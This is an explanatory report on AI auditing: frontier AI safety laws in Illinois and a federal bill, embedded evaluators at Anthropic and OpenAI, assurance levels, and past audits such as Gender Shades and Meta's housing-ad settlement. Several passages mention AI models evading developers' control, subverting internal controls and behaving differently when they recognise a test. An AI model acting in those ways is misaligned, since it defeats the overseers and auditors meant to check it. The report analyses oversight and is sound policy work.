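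The act's main duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, these are companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must state the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft.

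From the same date, or 90 days after first qualifying, a developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the act also sets requirements on the auditor's access. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

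Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so the fine alone may not deter it much, and a published report that it broke its own safety rules might be a stronger deterrent.

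This is a compliance audit, in which the developer writes the framework and chooses the thresholds, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed them. The state requires the framework to cover certain topics, but the invented developer's 60% threshold could pass without anyone asking why it wasn't 30%.

The framework, the risk assessments and the incident reports also do not cover discrimination or privacy. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. A model that rejected every job applicant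 over 50 or revealed patients' medical records would not meet that definition. The security rules protect the company's model weights but not its users' data. Other laws cover those harms, but a clean report under this act provides no evidence about them.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a wider audit, covering four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks,
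- unintended behaviour, such as faulty advice or the pursuit of a wrong goal,
- theft of models or users' data, and
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

Privacy gets some attention, but the audit would cover discrimination only if it counted as unintended behaviour. Auditors would check the company's claims and also compare its practices with the law and industry best practice. This comparison goes some way towards judging whether the practices are adequate.

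The proposal grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while at the higher levels the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation. To check the invented developer's promise about its weights, an AAL-1 auditor might read the company's list of people who can copy them. AAL-2 calls for more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, so the auditor might inspect the access system and interview the engineers who run it. At AAL-4 the auditor must be able to rule out significant deception, such as a second copy of the weights on computers the company never mentioned.

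*Frontier AI Auditing* describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The technology and procedures needed for audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 don't exist yet, so every current audit leaves some room for a determined company to deceive its auditor.

It also recommends that findings expire. A report on the model that scored 52% would state which version and safeguards it covered, and would expire when either changed. Otherwise, a yearly audit like Illinois's could describe a model that the company had replaced months earlier.

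Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal. These organisations assess frontier models and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. They also know better than most people what companies have refused to show them.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on their premises. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR would get "employee-like access". Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions.

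On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out theirs, which compare with METR's at Anthropic as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
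|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
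| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | No information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Can it tell readers how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's work at OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities in searching that run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed. Goodfire studies models' internal workings, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion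 and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a much larger conflict of interest than one that only hopes to be hired again.

Payment varies too. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace. AI companies supply METR with access and tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, despite saying it would prefer pooled or government funding. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so a finding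 that discouraged its clients from using AI could hurt its main business.

Most of this work is evaluation rather than auditing in the strict sense, because nobody has set the criteria for passing in advance. Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit. Apollo will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. One clear case in the records would refute that claim.

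### How free are they?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

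The rules on talking to employees may matter most. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to tell the team that a monitoring system had been off for a week would have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally, but that process is riskiest for employees with the most serious problems to report.

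OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to make up for, because companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them, and the public would hear nothing from Transluce about a fault in such a model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

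Anthropic's arrangement has already allowed extensive redaction. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

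Redaction had mattered less in METR's earlier work. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found the redactions "justified on balance". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from noted exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Redaction may have mattered more in the November assessment because research methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, or because METR had deeper access and so had more secrets to leave out. Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgement where they would normally check its evidence. Anthropic alone decided what to remove, though its reason is plausible.

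### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would take some of these choices away from the companies. Its July text assigns compliance and adequacy to different auditors.

The compliance audit resembles Illinois's. It would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Every year, these developers would hire a third party to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, including unredacted documents. The developer could require the auditor to read them on the premises and could restrict note-taking.

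Developers with three-year revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an adequacy assessment at least every six months. Only a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) could do this assessment, whereas using one of California's IVOs is voluntary.

The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. The public would see a redacted version, as in the voluntary arrangements, but officials could demand the unredacted report and have the department rule on any redaction that seemed too broad.

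The IVO has to judge whether a company's safeguards are "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. The safeguards are adequate if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $10 billion, but not if it is 1 in 100, an expected loss of $100 billion. Nobody has a test that can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. The standard also requires weighing the gains of a model's customers against the deaths of people who may never have used it, which is more a political judgement than a technical one.

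The rules could cover fewer developers over time. The department could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not be covered.

### The White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite another federal initiative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic signed it in September 2026 and describes it as a pledge by companies to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the government's approach as self-policing and argues that OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff exposed the risks of that approach. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he has seen companies from the perspective of people who fell out with them.

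Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the accord, and finds this plausible. If they do, a company can fulfill the accord while choosing its assessors, limiting what they examine and redacting what they write. That would make the accord much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let a company choose among licensed IVOs but not decide what they may examine.

### Who licenses, who sets the standard, who can stop a release?

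Illinois lets developers choose their auditor, provided the auditor is independent and competent. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license IVOs and revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with government approval of its standards. A nonprofit could probably revise its rules faster than a government department, and a change of administration would disrupt it less. It would also need funding, and the AI companies have the most money to offer.

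A licence gives an auditor a reason to be strict, since it could lose its business by approving a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act weakens that incentive by making IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Without some protection, most firms might refuse the work, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could ruin them.

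The standard for these audits is just as contested. In Illinois, the developer largely sets its own standard. Under the federal bill, the department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and each IVO would propose its own tests for the department to approve. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for its assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. Time to fix a security hole protects users, but a long delay could keep a finding quiet until after a release. A fixed limit, like the 30 days in the Pymetrics audit, would therefore be safer than an open-ended delay.

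METR's team at Anthropic can publish an unfavorable finding but can't stop a release. Transluce can take its concerns to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain says this committee "supposedly" has the power to halt releases, and the doubt is understandable because an assessor can't make the committee act. The main sanctions in Illinois are fines.

Under the FRONTIER Act, which goes furthest, an IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines the term as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A court might therefore accept an order against a model that is dangerous now, even if nobody expects an attack this week. For lesser faults, a negative opinion would not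 automatically stop a release, though the Commerce Department could write rules that require corrections.

Leaving the decision to an official makes sense because an IVO that could block a release on its own might cost a company billions by mistake, and companies would put enormous pressure on it. But an official can ignore a sound warning, for instance because the developer is important to the economy or the military.

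### Do the methods lag behind the models?

Opponents of compulsory audits argue that nobody yet knows how to evaluate these models well enough. According to an article on the website The State of AI, their reasons are that experts have not agreed on methods, no body accredits assessors, and standards take years to write while developers release models within weeks.

The technical part of this objection is strong. OpenAI explains that a model using tools and working through long tasks can perform very differently depending on its "harness", the software that gives it tools, manages its information and helps it recover from mistakes. If the invented developer's model fails the virus test with a simple harness, a criminal with a better one might still succeed. Apollo Research and OpenAI also found in earlier joint work that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Even with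 close access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about much of the redacted evidence in METR's November assessment, which had several plausible interpretations.

The State of AI replies that the criteria auditors now use to check companies' computer security also had to be written from scratch. That is a good argument for starting, but it doesn't show that the science of evaluation will catch up. The FRONTIER Act deals with the problem more directly. IVOs would have to explain how their methods would keep pace, and could lose their licences if the methods became obsolete. They would also have to report within seven days if a model's new abilities overturned an earlier finding.

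The objection also applies much more strongly to judging adequacy than to checking compliance. An auditor can count the accounts that can copy a model's weights, or find out whether staff ran a test before or after the release, without a mature science of evaluation. Illinois's audit could therefore work reasonably well with today's methods, although a company can follow its framework faithfully and still have a dangerous model.

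To judge adequacy, assessors can examine the company's own argument that a model is safe instead of trying to prove it themselves. In May, for example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research and development, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer can find a gap in an argument without a perfect test of the model. If the reviewer can't tell whether the argument holds, at present the developer usually decides whether to go ahead.

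## Do audits change how AI systems behave?

An audit produces information that, as Diakopoulos points out, other people then have to understand and use. A finding has an effect only if someone reads it, has a reason to act on it and has the power to make the auditee change. Often no one person meets all three conditions. If the invented hospital's audit shows an impact ratio of 0.70 for women, a rejected nurse has reason to act but can't change the cut-off, while the hospital's director can change it but may not want to pay for a new tool. In New York, even a regulator who read a bad result couldn't use the audit law to make the employer fix the tool.

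### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a face in a photograph as male or female. Existing sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

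In spring 2017 the three programs classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, but they misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women, compared with less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have explained this gap, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and included people of many skin tones. They found much the same pattern there.

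They sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two took about 190 days. Deb Raji and Joy Buolamwini then repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, which appeared in 2019. They added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos:

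| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

There are good reasons to think the audit helped. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they announced their new versions, and errors fell most for the group it had singled out. But this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they could have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers had also chosen the named companies partly for their importance in the market, and large companies may have updated their software sooner anyway, which a comparison of only five companies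 can't rule out.

The size of the improvement also depends on who measures it. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. It reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found. Amazon and the ACLU had a similar disagreement over confidence thresholds.

Later tests supported the idea that companies respond to being named, but also showed that the response can be narrow. Amazon updated its software after *Actionable Auditing* named it. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task for which auditors had publicly criticised them. It suggests that public audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors examine. A US government test of 189 face recognition algorithms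 in 2019 also found serious problems with a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. This error is probably more dangerous than misclassifying gender, because a false match can get someone arrested.

In one of the repairs, IBM assembled a set of photographs from the website Flickr to make its training data more diverse, but the site's users had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

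Nobody had the legal power to make these companies change, but they sold competing versions of the same service, so a customer who read the results could switch to a competitor. The repair also made the products more accurate overall, which benefited the companies. An auditor can't count on these incentives when fairness costs money, as it would have at Upstart, where the lenders and investors expected to earn less from a fairer model.

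### Meta's housing advertisements

Publicity achieved much less at Facebook. According to ProPublica, nearly six years passed between its first report that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and the company's settlement with the federal government. During that time, journalists and researchers kept finding problems that the company promised to fix. An earlier settlement, with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019, forced some changes, but researchers who then tested the company's tools for choosing an audience still found bias.

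In June 2022 the U.S. Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled at once. According to the department, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and stopped using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements. Meta also had to build a "Variance Reduction System" to correct differences in who saw these advertisements. Such differences can arise even if an advertiser wants to reach everyone, because Meta's algorithms decide which eligible users see an advertisement.

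Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works. Once an advertisement is running, the system compares each group's share of its showings with that group's share of all the advertisements that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. For sex, the difference, or variance, is:

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

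Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and Meta shows an advertisement 1,200 times to men and 800 times to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.10, so 10% of the showings would have to move from men to women to match that audience. Meta auctions each chance to show an advertisement, so the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to shift the balance.

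A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sets out how many advertisements had to stay within each limit. For those shown more than 1,000 times, the first and final targets were:

| Variance | By April 2023 | By December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% of advertisements | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
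| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% |

Meta hired the consultancy Guidehouse as the outside reviewer, with the department's consent. Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met the targets for January to April 2023 and, in its fifth report, for May to August 2024. But its evidence came from Meta, which supplied totals for each advertisement every four months. Guidehouse used these to recalculate the variance and check how many advertisements were within the limits. It didn't run test advertisements or have access to Meta's internal data, so it had little means of checking the totals. Even if the totals were accurate, those for race would rest on estimates from surnames and postcodes, and errors in such estimates tend to make gaps look smaller.

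Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by buying pairs of identical campaigns, one with the system switched on and one without. The system reduced variance, but it also made each person more expensive to reach, so ads reached fewer people for the same budget.

That outcome was possible because the targets measured equality between groups and ignored how many people saw an advertisement. The following invented example, in which nobody sees the advertisement twice, shows two ways to bring the variance down to zero:

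| What $100 buys | Men | Women | Variance | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 1,200 | 800 | 10% | 5 cents |
| Show it to fewer men | 800 | 800 | 0% | 6.25 cents |
| Show it to fewer men and more women | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 5 cents |

Both corrections would satisfy the reviewer, but the first, known as levelling down, gives no woman an opportunity she didn't have before. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an advertisement's budget between groups, and found that this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Meta could therefore have met the settlement's goals without making advertisements more expensive.

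Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, describes another weakness, which is that the variance formula counts showings instead of people. If Meta showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance would be zero.

The targets also gave every advertisement equal weight. Suppose Meta ran 92 advertisements with 1,000 showings each and eight with a million each. It could meet the 91.7% target by correcting only the 92 small ones, although those accounted for about 1% of all showings. Imana and colleagues show that the terms permitted this, which doesn't mean Meta did it.

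The targets applied only until the agreement ended, which was due to happen on 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* recorded no early termination as of November 2025. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but after the agreement expired, the obvious way to hold it to any target would have been another federal case, which the government's retreat from disparate-impact claims makes less likely.

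The settlement is better evidence than Gender Shades that outside pressure changed a system, because a court order required Meta to build something new. It is weaker evidence that people benefited, since Guidehouse could confirm that a ratio had improved, but nobody has shown that more women or Black users saw housing advertisements as a result.

### Audit washing

In a July 2023 update to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta announced that an independent reviewer had verified its compliance. It called the report "another step to help advance fairness and equity". The compliance claim was accurate, but a reader could easily have misread it to mean that an outsider had tested the advertising system.

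Audit washing happens when a company uses an inadequate audit to claim credit it hasn't earned. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing, in which a company takes trivial steps to gain a reputation for protecting the environment. The paper warns that a poor audit can be worse than none if it deflects attention from a harm or excuses it.

HireVue, which critics accused of misrepresenting ORCAA's narrow audit, is the clearest example in AI. The company later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but Birhane and colleagues note that it said this only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. They also report criticism that the audit was too general to support any specific demand. On their account, the threat of regulatory action probably influenced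 HireVue's decision more than the audit did, although nobody outside the company can be sure.

Even before AI audits, a company could pass an outside assessment while breaking the law. When the Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an assessment, which compares the company with its own goals. The German Marshall Fund describes one that suggested Google had complied perfectly, during a period when courts had ruled against Google over its services, including in cases that suggested it had broken wiretapping law.

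A critical audit can also lead to little change. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, and Megan Cacace of Relman Colfax, the law firm that later monitored Upstart. Their 89-page final report in 2020 called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal" and criticised its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of the proposals but said the company would not make every change. The auditors were evidently independent and newspapers covered their report widely, but neither they nor anyone else could compel Facebook to act.

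### Which audits lead to action

Birhane and colleagues looked for patterns across many more cases. They examined the 341 academic studies and the work of selected journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and public bodies. They also searched reports and news coverage for documented consequences.

They judged that journalists' audits had the most impact. Audits by ProPublica and The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, contributed to new regulation and to changes at large companies. One investigation led to the abolition of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich patients in cities. Campaign groups often got results through the courts. In Idaho, the ACLU won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm in Britain, helped stop the Home Office from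 using an algorithm to sort visa applications.

The effects of audits by consultancies were mostly unclear, partly because clients keep the results private. Academic audits often ended with publication, and only 14% of the abstracts of studies testing a product, model or algorithm mentioned "accountability". The academic studies with the most visible effects tended to name a company publicly and attract attention from the press, campaigners or regulators, and Gender Shades did all of this.

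Birhane and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the type of auditor matters less than what the auditor does. Journalists choose a specific target, find people it has harmed and tell the public, and an academic could do the same. But if the target is narrow, the company may fix only what the auditor named, as the later face-analysis tests illustrate.

These findings are useful but probably make audits look more effective than they are. Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations, which tend to be prominent because of their successes, and counted a broad range of effects, including media coverage. It is also hard to say how much any one audit contributed. For example, they credit Foxglove with the reversal of the algorithm that graded English school-leavers in 2020, but students were also protesting and their parents were putting pressure on the government.

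### Legal protection for audited companies

Protecting companies in court if they pass an audit also gives them a reason to act. Early versions of California's SB 813 would have given a company some immunity from lawsuits if an independent verification organization certified that it met a heightened standard of care. Andrew Freedman co-founded Fathom, the non-profit that backed the bill. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reports that he accepts certified companies would still pose some risk but argues it would be lower than the industry standard.

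Supporters can point out that a voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to take part. Without protection, a bad audit result can help people who sue the company, which may be why some New York employers withheld their audits.

Critics doubt that the public would get enough in return. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This is partly because developers would choose their own assessors. Suppose a developer expects to pay $5 million a year in damages, and a certificate would cut this to $1 million. A strict assessor would require $3 million a year in safety work, while a lenient one would require none. Both certificates give the same immunity, so the developer saves $3 million a year by choosing the lenient assessor. The people its system harms lose most of their compensation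 and are no safer. Licensing could remove the worst assessors, but only if the state checked their work.

The bill did not become law in 2025. California enacted a version in September 2026 that makes an audit relevant in a lawsuit over harm, but not decisive. A careful company can still use a thorough audit to show a court that it took precautions. An injured person can argue that the assessor was lenient, so a weak certificate should give the company less protection.

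### Who pays

Public figures on the cost of AI audits are scarce, and those that exist often combine the cost of the audit with the cost of complying. Consumer Finance Monitor (2023) predicted that compliance would cost Meta much more than the $115,054 penalty, but gave no estimate. The lack of figures is a serious problem for developers deciding whether they can afford an audit and for legislators deciding whether to require one.

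The company that pays the auditor may not bear the whole cost. Meta paid Guidehouse, but advertisers paid more to reach each person, and Meta didn't tell them how the system had changed their bids. People looking for homes were also less likely to see an advertisement. Guidehouse received no information about these effects, so it could not report them.

Auditors who work without the company's cooperation have to find their own funding. Imana and colleagues used only the access any advertiser has, so others can repeat their work if they also buy advertisements. Low prices are also a risk, since the cheapest environmental audits in Gujarat were priced below the cost of doing the measurements properly.

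### What the effective audits had in common

When a system changed, auditors had usually published a specific fault in a named company's product, and the company stood to lose by ignoring it. The face-analysis companies faced pressure from rivals and customers, and Meta faced it from the Justice Department. HireVue's audit didn't identify a specific fault, and nobody could enforce the recommendations of Facebook's civil rights audit. Compulsion isn't always necessary. The developer of the US health algorithm worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a fairer version, although no regulator had ordered it to.

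The pattern is plausible, but the evidence that audits caused these changes is weak. Researchers rarely return to a system after an audit that nobody noticed, so audits that changed nothing are probably missing from the record. Where a system did change, the audit usually coincided with lawsuits, press coverage or protests. The randomised trial in Gujarat avoided these problems, but it compared ways of hiring auditors to check pollution from industrial plants, so it doesn't show whether auditing an AI system changes how the system behaves.

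Researchers could run a similar trial on AI. They could test 40 hiring tools, publish the results for 20 chosen at random, and test all 40 again six months later. If those 20 improved more than the others, the only serious explanation besides the audit would be chance, and the researchers could calculate how likely chance alone was to produce the difference. But they would have to keep quiet for six months about any discrimination they found in the other 20, while employers went on using those tools to reject people.
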